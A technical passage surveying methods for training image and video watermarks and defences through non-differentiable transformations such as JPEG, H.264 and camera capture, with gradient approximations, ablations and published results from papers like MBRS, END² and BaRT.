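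They took the photographs in advance instead. Their dataset has over a million photographs from all 25 pairings of five displays and five cameras, each cropped and straightened to line up with the original image. They trained a network to predict the photograph from the original. Its loss combined squared pixel error with a small term that compares features inside a pretrained classifier. Training this network took seven days, and training the embedder and extractor through the frozen network took another 18 hours.

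On real devices, the average bit error rate was 7.4% with the camera facing the screen and 14.1% at an angle of 45 degrees. The same system trained without the stand-in had an error rate of about 50%, no better than random guessing. Its embedder spread faint, nearly uniform changes over the whole image, while the embedder trained with the stand-in wrote patches whose strength varied from place to place.

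This is good evidence that training must include the distortion, but like Video Seal's compression tests, it doesn't isolate the gradient's contribution. The extractor in the failed version had also never trained on distorted pictures.

The stand-in also worked less well for some devices outside its training data. Error rates were 7.3% and 9.2% with a new Sony camera and two new laptops, but 17.6% and 20.5% with a Nikon camera. *A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) criticises the resources needed to train on 1.9 terabytes of photographs and calls the performance unsatisfactory, especially on unknown devices. It contrasts this with RIHOOP, a 2020 system that simulates the camera with differentiable 3D rendering and needs no such dataset.

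### Imitating video codecs

A video codec is harder to imitate than JPEG because it predicts blocks from their neighbours and from other frames before rounding. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* adds that the distortion depends on the content, the encoder's settings and how it groups frames, and concludes that no compact differentiable formula reproduces it. This complexity makes a learned stand-in attractive but also reduces the accuracy of its fit.

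In *DVMark*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a small 3D convolutional network, called CompressionNet, to reproduce the output of H.264 at a constant rate factor of 25. They then froze it and used it as one of ten random distortions while training a video watermark. The watermark puts 96 bits into each clip of eight frames, which are 128 by 128 pixels.

CompressionNet's output matched the real codec's with a PSNR of 33.3 decibels, a typical error of 5.5 grey levels. The watermarked videos matched the originals at 37.0 decibels, so the watermark typically changed pixel values by only about 3.6 grey levels. Because CompressionNet's error was larger than the watermark it was supposed to pass on or erase, its PSNR can't show whether it treats the watermark as H.264 does.

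The watermark nevertheless survived real compression fairly well. At a rate factor of 22, milder than the one used in training, the extractor read 92.9% of the bits correctly, compared with 79.9% for HiDDeN applied to each frame and 89.3% for an older wavelet-based method. DVMark did worst under H.264, with accuracy of at least 97% under every other distortion in the comparison. DVMark's architecture also differs from those of the other two methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate CompressionNet's effect.

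CompressionNet imitates one codec at one setting, while the network in *Differentiable Proxy Learning for Adaptive Quantization Control in H.264 Video Coding* (Xu and Bajić, 2026) covers a range of settings. Xu and Bajić started from a neural image codec and trained it to match both the pictures and the file sizes that H.264 produces when it compresses single frames. The network is also differentiable in the quantisation parameter, which controls how coarsely H.264 rounds, because it takes a weighted average over neighbouring settings, much like the soft quantisers used for JPEG.

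They note that researchers have rarely measured how faithful such networks are, and they measured their own. At equal PSNR, the stand-in needed 4.75% fewer bits than H.264 when the whole image had one setting, and 15.01% fewer when each 16 by 16 block had its own. At low bitrates, its images were noticeably smoother, with weaker block edges. Squared error favours this kind of averaging, so a generator trained through the network would be exposed to fewer blocking artefacts than real H.264 creates.

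Xu and Bajić then froze the stand-in and used it to train a second network, which chooses the quantisation parameters. On the real codec, choosing them block by block reduced the bitrate by 17.12% at equal segmentation accuracy. The gradient was therefore accurate enough for choosing settings, despite the stand-in's optimistic compression. Watermarks are a harder test for a stand-in because they depend on faint details in the pixels.

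Watermarking research also continues to simulate the codec. *DINVMark* (2025) trains through a differentiable simulator of video compression. *COVER* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of differentiable surrogates for the main ways practical codecs degrade a video. Its embedder writes the message into the latents of a frozen video autoencoder rather than directly into the pixels.

The dependence on particular codecs and settings has led others to avoid learned stand-ins. Pesnel, Le Tanou and colleagues (2026), in *A Projection-Based Surrogate Gradient Interpretation for Neural Codec Wrappers*, train one network that prepares a video for compression and another that restores it afterwards. They run the real codec forward and use this Jacobian backward:

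$$J = I - \frac{\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\bar\varepsilon)^{\top}}{N\sigma^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon = T(u)-u$ is the compression error, $\bar\varepsilon$ its mean, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $N$ the number of values in the video. The mean is close to zero, so $J$ is almost the identity with the direction of the compression error removed. Removing this direction makes a large difference when the loss measures how far the restored video is from the original, since the gradient of that loss may lie mostly along the error. The gradient of a watermark's extraction loss is less likely to align with the error, so in that case the method would probably act much like the straight-through estimator.

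Pesnel and colleagues compared this with a differentiable codec built by hand. At full resolution, their method reduced the bitrate of x264, a widely used H.264 encoder, by 7.70% at equal PSNR, compared with 0.56% for the hand-built codec. With the video scaled down by a factor of four, the reductions were 23.59% and 10.62%. The comparison strongly favors running the real codec, but it didn't include a learned stand-in.

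### Estimating a gradient from queries

A program can also estimate the gradient by running the transformation and the downstream model on slightly different images and comparing the losses. Let $u$ be an image with $d$ values, $r_1,\dots,r_q$ random directions of length 1, and $\mu$ a small step. The estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{d}{\mu}\left(L(u+\mu r_i)-L(u)\right)r_i$$

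For a smooth loss and a small $\mu$, the difference divided by $\mu$ is the slope along $r_i$, which equals $r_i^{\top}g$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Multiplying by $r_i$ gives the part of the gradient that lies in that direction. A random direction captures on average $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so the factor $d$ makes the average over all directions equal $g$.

Single estimates are far from that average. The squared length of $d\,(r_i^{\top}g)\,r_i$ averages $d\lVert g\rVert^2$, so the mean squared error with $q$ directions is

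$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2 = \frac{d-1}{q}\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With 192 queries, the typical error is four times as long as the gradient. With the same number of queries, it is 32 times as long for a 256-by-256-pixel colour image, because a random direction in a larger space overlaps less with the gradient.

Changing one value at a time avoids this noise:

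$$\hat g = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{L(u+\mu e_i)-L(u)}{\mu}\,e_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Only the error from the finite step remains, but the program needs one query for every value in the image.

Rounding makes the step size $\mu$ hard to choose. In the toy example with a loss of $(v-5)^2$, $u = 3.3$ rounds to 3. A step of 0.1 doesn't change the rounded value, so the estimate is zero, like the exact derivative. A step of 0.5 reaches 3.8, which rounds to 4, so the estimate is −6. From $u = 3.45$, a step of 0.1 crosses the rounding threshold and gives an estimate of −30. Small steps thus give mostly zeros and a few very large numbers. Larger steps give steadier estimates, but they estimate the slope of a smoothed version of the loss.

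The program needs this estimate only at the generator's output. From there, it can backpropagate through the generator as usual, so the number of generator weights doesn't affect the number of queries.

### A denoiser in front of a model that only answers queries

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, used such estimates to protect a classifier whose owner won't reveal its weights. They put a denoiser, a kind of purifier, in front of it. The combined system classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This voting makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain length can change the answer.

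The denoiser has two losses. One compares the cleaned image with the original, so its gradient doesn't pass through the classifier. The other compares the classifier's outputs for the two images, so its gradient does pass through the classifier and has to be estimated.

Estimating it for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image worked badly. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image to a short list of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from them. They first trained it to reproduce ordinary images. They then froze the decoder and treated it as part of the hidden model:

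$$u \;\rightarrow\; \text{denoiser} \;\rightarrow\; \text{encoder} \;\rightarrow\; z \;\rightarrow\; \text{decoder} \;\rightarrow\; \text{hidden classifier}$$

Queries now estimate the gradient at $z$, which has only 192 values, and exact backpropagation carries it through the encoder and the denoiser. With 192 random directions, the formula above puts the mean squared error at about $\lVert g\rVert^2$ instead of $16\lVert g\rVert^2$. The same number of queries is also enough to change every value of $z$ once. In the results below, certified accuracy is the share of images with a correct answer that provably holds for every perturbation up to length 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

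| How the denoiser gets its gradient | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, no autoencoder | 71.80% | 30.22% |
| 192 random directions, no autoencoder | 44.81% | 5.06% |
| 192 random directions, autoencoder | 63.13% | 27.84% |
| Each of 192 values in turn, autoencoder | 72.23% | 35.50% |
| Exact, autoencoder | 75.97% | 38.50% |

Some of the gain comes from the autoencoder itself, because it also raised accuracy with exact gradients. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it smooths the classifier further. The fairest measure of the estimate's effect is the difference between the last two rows, where it lowers standard accuracy by 3.7 points and certified accuracy by 3.0 points.

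The loss of accuracy was greater on larger images. For STL-10, whose images are 96 by 96 pixels, the autoencoder reduced each image from 27,648 values to 576. Standard accuracy was 45.67% with estimated gradients and 54.26% with exact gradients. The paper suggests that the autoencoder may have removed too much detail, and that noisy estimates do more harm on a dataset with so few labelled images.

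A watermark embedder could use the same arrangement only if the decoder can reproduce the watermark. A decoder trained to rebuild ordinary photographs from a sixteenth as many numbers is likely to lose faint, fine patterns.

### Cost, bias and variance

A learned stand-in requires most of its work up front. Wengrowski and Dana collected photographs and spent seven days fitting their network, after which each training step needed only one extra forward and backward pass. Estimating gradients from queries requires no fitting but slows every training step. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took Zhang and colleagues about 29 minutes with 192 queries per estimate, compared with one minute using exact gradients and no autoencoder. Over the 600 epochs of their main schedule, that is 12 days instead of 10 hours. A DVMark clip has 393,216 values, so estimating a single gradient by changing each value in turn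 would take 393,216 runs of the codec.

The errors also behave differently over a long training run. Noise in the query estimates is independent from step to step, so much of it averages out in the generator's weights, as it does with random crops. The stand-in adds no noise, but its derivative error is systematic. If it passes a frequency that the real transformation removes, every training step pushes the embedder towards that frequency, and the problem grows with more training. The finite-difference step biases the query estimates too, but they measure the real transformation, so training on them can't reward a signal that survives only in a simulation.

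Queries are therefore practical when the gradient has few dimensions, such as a handful of codec settings or a short latent. For full images, a learned stand-in is usually practical where queries are not, and is the natural choice when the real transformation can't run during training. For software codecs, the straight-through estimator is an alternative to both, and needs only one run of the codec per image and no fitting. Fernandez writes that it often does as well as a differentiable approximation or better. That matches the move from DVMark's CompressionNet to the straight-through training of Video Seal and Pixel Seal, though neither system's published tests include a learned stand-in trained under the same conditions.

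## Training on real compression without a gradient to the generator

Watermark training can work without sending the generator, here the embedder, any gradient through the compression, unlike methods that use smooth formulas, straight-through estimators, learned stand-ins or query estimates. The extractor learns from images that have actually been compressed, while the embedder learns only from images that can give it a gradient, such as uncompressed ones. In published tests, the results of this approach range from almost no errors to little better than guessing, depending mainly on whether the embedder keeps learning after the extractor starts training on compressed images.

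### Two-stage training

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Two-stage Separable Deep Learning Framework for Practical Blind Watermarking*, split training into two stages so that they could train on distortions that have no differentiable simulation. They first train the embedder and extractor together on undistorted images, with a discriminator that helps to hide the watermark. They then freeze the embedder and train only the extractor on distorted watermarked images.

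The second stage solves

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,m}\left[L\left(M_\phi\left(T(G_\theta(x,m))\right),\,m\right)\right]$$

where $G_\theta$ is the embedder, $M_\phi$ the extractor, $x$ an image and $m$ its message. Only $\phi$ changes, so $T$ can be a video codec, a filter in a phone app, or a printer and a camera. The program can even distort a large set of marked images in advance and reuse them, because the embedder no longer changes. Image quality stays fixed for the same reason.

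The drawback is that the embedder never learns to put the signal where it will survive compression. In the first stage, it is trained to make the least visible change that the extractor can read in a clean image, with no penalty for using details that compression will erase.

Suppose the embedder writes a bit by adding 3 to a coefficient for a one and subtracting 3 for a zero. Without compression, an extractor can learn to read this at any frequency. At a high frequency with a quantisation table entry of 100, the original coefficient is usually close to zero, so JPEG rounds both versions to 0. The two compressed images are then identical, so no extractor can do better than chance.

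At a low frequency with an entry of 16, the original coefficient varies widely from block to block. The two versions differ by 6, so they fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold in about 6/16, or 37.5%, of the blocks. If the embedder repeats the bit across many blocks, an extractor can learn to recover it. The second stage can therefore train the extractor to find any signal that survives, but it can't move the signal from the high frequency to the low one.

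Later tests of the method fit this account. *END²* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared several watermarking methods trained on a mixture of distortions, with the watermarks adjusted to be equally visible. The two-stage method read 99.85% of the bits correctly after a rotation of 10 degrees, but only 60.18% after a strong blur and 55.21% after JPEG at quality 50. The extractor learned to cope with rotation, which moves the signal. Blur and JPEG remove fine detail, which probably carried much of the signal.

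### Mixing real and simulated JPEG

MBRS, the system of Jia and colleagues, takes its name from "mini-batch of real and simulated JPEG compression". It never freezes the embedder. For each mini-batch of 16 images, the program picks real JPEG, simulated JPEG or no compression at random. The simulation is the HiDDeN mask, which keeps only low frequencies. The embedder and extractor use the same losses throughout, but the extraction loss reaches them differently:

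| Mini-batch | Images that train the extractor | Extraction gradient at the embedder |
|---|---|---|
| Real JPEG | Really compressed | Zero |
| Simulated JPEG | Stripped of high frequencies | Passes through the coefficients that the mask keeps |
| No compression | Clean marked images | Passes unchanged |

A small network that spreads the message over the image also comes before the compression, so the same applies to its weights.

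In a real JPEG batch, the embedder's only new gradient comes from the image-quality losses, which push it to make the mark fainter. Jia and colleagues argue that momentum compensates for this. They train with Adam, an optimiser that moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients. With Adam's default settings, 90% of the earlier average remains after one real JPEG batch, and 73% after three in a row, so the embedder keeps moving in a direction that helps extraction.

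Momentum is probably not essential, though. Plain gradient descent with small steps would also follow the average gradient over many batches. If the three kinds of batch are equally common, the extraction loss reaches the embedder in two thirds of them. Its average weight relative to the squared image error then falls from 10 to about 6.7, which still pushes the embedder strongly toward writing a readable message. The experiments did not include training without momentum.

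The effect of the real JPEG batches on the extractor seems more important. These batches train the extractor to rely on the parts of the signal that survive compression. In the next uncompressed batch, the extractor's gradient is largest for those parts, and the embedder strengthens them. The embedder adapts to JPEG through the extractor's weights, much as it does with a straight-through estimator.

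An ablation, in which Jia and colleagues removed one or two kinds of batch at a time, supports this explanation. They tested each model on real JPEG at quality 50, after adjusting the strength of the mark so that image quality was similar in most cases:

| Mini-batches used in training | Bit error rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 35.65% |
| Simulated and uncompressed | 36.18% |
| Simulated and real | 0.0991% |
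| Real and uncompressed | 0.0084% |
| All three | 0.0040% |

Training on real JPEG makes by far the largest difference. Without it, the networks overfit to the mask. They read messages well after simulated compression, so the training loss is already low and does little to improve their performance on real JPEG.

The simulation, by contrast, is almost unnecessary. Training with only real JPEG and uncompressed batches gives one wrong bit in about 12,000, and adding simulated JPEG improves this to one in 25,000. Another training run might not reproduce such a small difference. The ablation does not include training on real JPEG alone.

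### Why the order of training matters

Two-stage training can also use simulated JPEG in its first stage, so that the embedder at least learns to avoid high frequencies. Jia and colleagues tested this variant with their own networks. All models that trained on real JPEG did so at quality 50, and the marks had nearly equal visibility. The bit error rates on real JPEG were:

| Training | Quality 90 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 |
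|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated JPEG throughout | 36.08% | 38.83% | 38.11% | 44.58% |
| Clean images, then real JPEG for the extractor | 14.20% | 27.21% | 33.72% | 39.88% |
| Simulated JPEG, then real JPEG for the extractor | 5.51% | 11.88% | 15.94% | 31.32% |
| MBRS | 0.00% | 0.00063% | 0.081% | 5.37% |

Like MBRS, the third method trains the embedder through the mask and the extractor on real JPEG, but it makes almost 200 times as many errors at quality 50. Its embedder stops training before the extractor has trained on any real JPEG images, so the embedder can't adjust to what the extractor later learns about which signals survive.

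Jia and colleagues liken two-stage training to a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step and can miss the best overall result. The comparison with MBRS supports their view. But the first and third rows suggest that training an extractor for a frozen embedder can help considerably if the embedder has already learned to favour low frequencies. This evidence is indirect, because the first row comes from a run they stopped early, before errors on real JPEG began to rise.

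The choice of simulation matters under strong compression, although MBRS barely needs its simulation at quality 50. In a separate comparison, Jia and colleagues replaced the mask with a version of Shin and Song's cubic formula that alters only coefficients near zero, while still training with real JPEG at quality 50. The error rate fell from 4.13% to 0.33% at quality 30, and from 26.32% to 15.79% at quality 10. At qualities 70 and 90, the mask was better by only thousandths of a percentage point. They kept the mask because people rarely compress pictures below quality 50.

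### Two extractors side by side

MBRS alternates between real compression for the extractor and usable gradients for the embedder. Sun and colleagues do both in the same batch. Their system, END², has two extractors with the same structure. One reads the clean marked image and sends its gradient back to the embedder. The other reads the distorted image, and its gradient stops at the distortion. An additional loss pulls the second extractor's internal features $z_s$ towards the first one's, $z_t$:

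$$L_{\text{align}} = 2 - 2\,\frac{z_s\cdot z_t}{\lVert z_s\rVert\,\lVert z_t\rVert}$$

A shared linear layer projects the features before this comparison. The loss is 0 when the projected features point in the same direction and 4 when they point in opposite directions. It updates only the extractor that reads distorted images.

This arrangement alone would train the extractor that guides the embedder only on clean images, as in the first stage of two-stage training. To avoid this, the program swaps the two extractors after every batch, so the embedder's gradient always comes from an extractor that trained on distorted images one batch earlier. After each step, the program also moves the weights of the extractor for clean images 0.1% of the way towards the other extractor's.

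Sun and colleagues measured the effect of each addition under a mixture of distortions. Two extractors without any link read 78.93% of the bits correctly. The alignment loss raised this to 86.79%, and adding the swap raised it to 93.96%. The complete method reached 94.55% with slightly less visible marks than the version without any link, so the gain didn't come from a stronger mark. This result fits the explanation for MBRS, in which the embedder needs gradients from an extractor trained on distorted images.

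Sun and colleagues trained models for JPEG and for four artistic style transfers, which they treated as black boxes. The embedders wrote visibly different patterns for different distortions, which also suggests that the embedder adapts.

On real JPEG, END² and the straight-through estimator performed almost equally well. When the methods were trained at quality 50 and compared at equal image quality, END² read 99.95% of the bits correctly, the straight-through "forward attack simulation layer" 99.76%, and two-stage training 74.58%. At quality 40, which none of the methods had trained on, the straight-through method read 96.39% correctly and END² 94.39%. For JPEG, it therefore seems to matter little whether the embedder's gradient comes from the clean image or the compressed one.

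The straight-through method was less accurate than END² on transformations that move pixels. In the comparison on mixed distortions, it was 70.63% accurate after rescaling, compared with 94.37% for END², and 89.38% accurate after a small shift, compared with 99.76%. This gap is consistent with the straight-through method returning the gradient to the wrong pixels. END² avoids the problem because its gradient does not pass through the transformation. Exact derivatives are also available for these operations, but may not be when an app applies an unknown combination of resizing and filtering.

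### Four extractors for one frozen embedder

In September 2026, Bistroń and Piotrowski tested extractor-only training more directly in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*. Their embedder divides a 256 by 256 image into a grid and writes one bit of the message into each square. They trained it with an extractor on undistorted images only, then froze it and compared four extractors that read its images.

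The first was the original extractor, trained without distortion. They fine-tuned the other three from it with the same settings and random seed. All three trained on a photometric mixture of colour changes, blur and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels. One used only this mixture, another added real H.264 compression to the mixture at constant rate factors from 16 to 23, and the last added real JPEG compression to the mixture at qualities from 75 to 95.

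The test used 64-bit messages and 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection. These are the bit error rates:

| Test distortion | Original extractor | Photometric | Photometric and H.264 | Photometric and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| H.264, rate factor 16 | 0.1091 | 0.1318 | 0.2033 | 0.1885 |
| H.264, rate factor 23 | 0.2987 | 0.3102 | 0.4001 | 0.3795 |
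| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.2879 | 0.3291 | 0.3723 | 0.3953 |
| Blur | 0.0164 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 5% | 0.4047 | 0.0751 | 0.4798 | 0.4465 |

Training on a codec made the extractor worse at reading images compressed with that codec, even at settings used in training. At H.264 rate factor 16, the error rate rose by 0.094, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.089 to 0.100. At JPEG quality 75, it rose by 0.107, with an interval of 0.103 to 0.112. The intervals come from comparing the extractors on the same images, so chance differences between photographs can't explain the result.

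Some of the increase did not come from compression. The photometric extractor was never trained on a codec, but its error rate also rose, by 0.023 for H.264 and 0.041 for JPEG. Adding the codec to training raised the error rate about 0.07 above that extractor's in both cases.

Fine-tuning did work for other distortions. Photometric training nearly eliminated errors on blurred images. It also reduced the error on salt-and-pepper noise from 0.4047 to 0.0751, even though no extractor had trained on that noise. Adding compression to the training mixture preserved the improvement on blur but removed the improvement on noise.

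Bistroń and Piotrowski offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation. If an extractor can't learn to read compressed images, the loss on those images still produces a gradient, which acts as noise and pulls the weights away from better solutions. This is consistent with the H.264 run, where validation error on blurred images fell a thousandfold over 62 epochs while error on compressed images stayed flat. They also argue more generally that the frozen embedder never prepared the signal for compression, so the information is missing before the extractor receives the image.

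Missing information could explain why training didn't help, but not why it reduced accuracy. At rate factor 16, the original extractor still read 89% of the bits correctly. The fine-tuned extractors started from its weights and became less accurate, so the cause must lie at least partly in the optimisation. An extractor fine-tuned on compression alone, without the photometric mixture, would have helped to identify the cause, but the comparison didn't include one.

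Making the mark stronger didn't solve the problem either. Bistroń and Piotrowski amplified it by half, which lowered image quality by 3.5 decibels, but the original extractor's error rate at JPEG quality 75 fell only from 0.2879 to 0.2460. This fits with most of the signal being in parts of the image that JPEG doesn't preserve well.

The contrast with blur also makes sense, because blur multiplies each frequency by a fixed factor, and an extractor can learn to compensate unless that factor is very small. JPEG can round a weak coefficient to zero, which leaves the extractor nothing to amplify.

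The study covers one family of embedders, one extractor architecture, one image size and one implementation of each codec. The researchers chose the shortest message, their easiest case, so longer messages in the same system would probably do no better. They write that they predict the result will hold for other extractors but have not measured this.

The grid is one reason for caution, because what an extractor can learn evidently depends on how the embedder lays out the message. Training another extractor on rotations of up to 10 degrees reduced the error rate at 5 degrees only from 0.0212 to 0.0184, while the two-stage method in the END² tests handled rotations of 10 degrees almost perfectly.

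### Why extractor fine-tuning helped Video Seal

Video Seal seems to contradict these results. Fernandez and colleagues also froze their embedder and kept training the extractor, and bit accuracy improved, including on H.264 at rate factor 30.

The main difference is the embedder's earlier training. Video Seal's embedder had trained on JPEG and H.264 with a straight-through estimator before it was frozen, so its signal already partly survived compression, and the extractor could still learn to read that signal better. In the 2026 study, the embedder had never trained on a distorted image.

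However, the embedder may not need to train on the codec, since adding compression only after the freeze made no significant difference. Video Seal's other training distortions include blurs up to 17 pixels wide, median filters and shrinking to 70% of the original size, all of which remove fine detail. These distortions probably push the signal towards the low frequencies that codecs keep.

This explanation is untested because Bistroń and Piotrowski did not freeze an embedder that had trained on blur. The systems also differ in that Video Seal's extractor combines evidence for each bit from the whole image and many frames, whereas each bit in the grid depends mainly on one 32-by-32-pixel square.

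MBRS and END² support Bistroń and Piotrowski's conclusion that the embedder has to acquire robustness to a codec, but not their conclusion that this requires a differentiable model of the codec. MBRS reached an error rate of 0.0084% when trained with only real JPEG and uncompressed batches. Its embedder could adapt because it kept training with an extractor that was learning to read compressed images.

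## What classifiers and purifiers learn when the attack's gradient is inaccurate

A classifier or purifier that comes after the transformation gets an exact gradient for its own weights, unlike a watermark embedder. Adversarial training can still fail, because the inner attack needs a gradient through the transformation. If that gradient is inaccurate, the attack finds weak examples, and the network learns to resist them without becoming robust to stronger ones.

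### How a weak attack lowers the training loss

Let $\delta_A$ be the perturbation that the inner attack finds, and let $\Delta_A$ be the amount by which its loss falls short of the worst case:

$$L(\phi,\, x+\delta_A,\, y) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\phi,\, x+\delta,\, y) - \Delta_A(\phi)$$

Robustness depends on the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations, but training computes only the loss at the perturbation the attack finds. That loss can fall because the worst case has improved or because the attack has become less effective, and it looks the same either way.

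A rough calculation shows how much wrong signs weaken an attack. For a small perturbation, a one-step attack raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(\hat g_i)\,g_i$, where $g$ is the true gradient and $\hat g$ is the attack's estimate. If every pixel's gradient has the same size and a share $w$ of the estimated signs are wrong, the attack keeps a fraction $1-2w$ of its effect. In the earlier noisy-gradient example, a single random draw gave the wrong sign 42% of the time, which would leave 16% of the effect. Averaging 25 draws reduced the share of wrong signs to 16%, which would leave 68%.

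A longer attack partly cancels random errors like these, but not the systematic error of a wrong derivative.

### Overfitting to one-step attacks

An attack can be weak even when its gradient is exact. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in a single step. It uses the exact gradient at the original image, but the gradient may be different where the step ends.

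Suppose the loss in one direction is $\delta(8-\delta)/16$, for perturbations $\delta$ between 0 and a limit of 8. The slope at 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to 8, where the loss is 0. PGD with steps of 2 reaches 4 after two steps, where the loss peaks at 1. Training on FGSM examples can't improve this network further, although a smaller perturbation still defeats it.

Early adversarial training used FGSM. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), this training seemed to withstand attackers with full access to the model until other researchers showed that it relied on gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model has no useful gradients for finding them. Athalye and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues (2018) for the finding that a network can learn to make its gradients point in the wrong direction. Sitawarin and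 colleagues cite the same work and Wong and colleagues (2020) for the finding that some networks overfitted to FGSM and were not robust under accurate evaluation.

None of these networks needed a non-differentiable transformation to go wrong. Adding one gives the inner attack a further source of error.

### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With $l$ levels and pixel values from 0 to 1, entry $k$ is 1 if the value is greater than $k/l$. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The entries jump from 0 to 1, so their derivative is zero almost everywhere, and ordinary PGD can't attack the pixels.

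Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an attack for the encoded values, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), and used seven steps of it as the inner attack in adversarial training. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence with BPDA, using the derivative of a gradual version of the encoding:

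$$g_k(x) = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

This derivative is 1 for every level below the pixel's value and 0 for every level above it. A pixel's gradient is therefore the sum of the gradients at the entries that are already 1. For a value of 0.66, these are the first six. The seventh contributes nothing, although it is the entry that would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Despite this crude approximation, BPDA was far stronger than LS-PGA:

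| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding and adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training on ordinary pixels | – | 47% |

Adding the encoding to adversarial training therefore reduced robustness by 17 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the inner attack, LS-PGA, because a network trained only on its examples couldn't adapt to a stronger attack. They didn't retrain the network with BPDA as the inner attack, which would have separated the harm done by weak examples from any harm done by the encoding itself.

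In the original evaluation, adversarial examples made for a different, adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, which had full access to the defended network, left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so this result already suggested that LS-PGA was failing to find examples that existed.

A purifier with poor gradients may add no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. They reported that it gave an ordinary classifier 46% robust accuracy, and they dismissed attacks through the whole system as too difficult because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that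 the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

### Random transformations with exact and approximate gradients

The clearest comparison of gradients comes from Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that Raff and colleagues published in 2019. BaRT applies randomly chosen transformations in random order to several copies of each image, then combines the classifier's predictions. Raff and colleagues reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences. Their attack got its gradient from small networks, each trained to approximate one transformation.

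Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and attacked it with several kinds of gradient. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, with ten transformations per copy, 40 PGD steps and a limit of 16/255. Their differentiable transformations included JPEG with the cubic approximation to rounding in both passes. The accuracies were:

| Gradient in the attack | 21 differentiable transformations | All 26 transformations |
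|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.43% | 88.10% |
| Exact | 26.06% | – |
| Exact where possible, learned stand-ins elsewhere | – | 25.24% |
| Identity | 41.25% | 36.49% |
| Learned stand-ins, identity for a few | 65.28% | 52.32% |

The defence is the same in every row of a column, so the differences within a column come entirely from the attack. With only the 21 differentiable transformations, the classifier's accuracy was two and a half times as high against an attack using learned stand-ins as against one using exact gradients. Adding the five non-differentiable transformations gave no measurable protection. When the attack had exact gradients for most of the transformations, accuracy was slightly lower with all 26 than with the 21.

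The stand-ins did worse than the identity, although they had been trained to imitate the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each stand-in has six convolutional layers, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while a random crop of a 224 by 224 image can move content much further. The fit may also be poor. The networks were trained on untransformed images, but in the attack most of them receive images that other transformations have already changed. Finally, the gradient passes through several stand-ins in a row, so one bad derivative can make the whole product inaccurate.

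How well a stand-in fit only weakly predicted how good its gradient was. Every stand-in had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That allows a typical error of up to 25 grey levels, which is larger than the attack's limit of 16.

### Adversarial training with a noisy but exact gradient

The standard attack on random transformations was too weak for adversarial training even when the transformations had exact derivatives. Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version of the random-transformation defence from differentiable transformations and tuned it for robustness. The model's accuracy on Imagenette was 70.79% under the standard attack, PGD with averaging over random draws, and 6.34% under an improved attack.

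Both attacks differentiate through the same transformations, so the gap comes mainly from noise in the gradient and from how each attack uses it. For example, the standard attack draws a new order of transformations for every copy. Using one order for all the copies in a step biases the gradient but makes it less noisy, and this change alone reduced accuracy from 70.79% to 51.44%. The final attack also uses a less noisy loss, gives more weight to gradients that bypass some of the network's layers, and combines several momentum terms.

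It still needs more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levels off, while ten steps are usually enough against an ordinary classifier. For adversarial training, Sitawarin and colleagues could afford only 50 steps:

| Defence | Imagenette, no attack | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
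| Ordinary adversarial training | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |

Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by only 2.3 on Imagenette, so the "large robustness gain" reported in the paper's abstract describes only the CIFAR-10 result. On both datasets, combining adversarial training with random transformations remained less robust than ordinary adversarial training without them.

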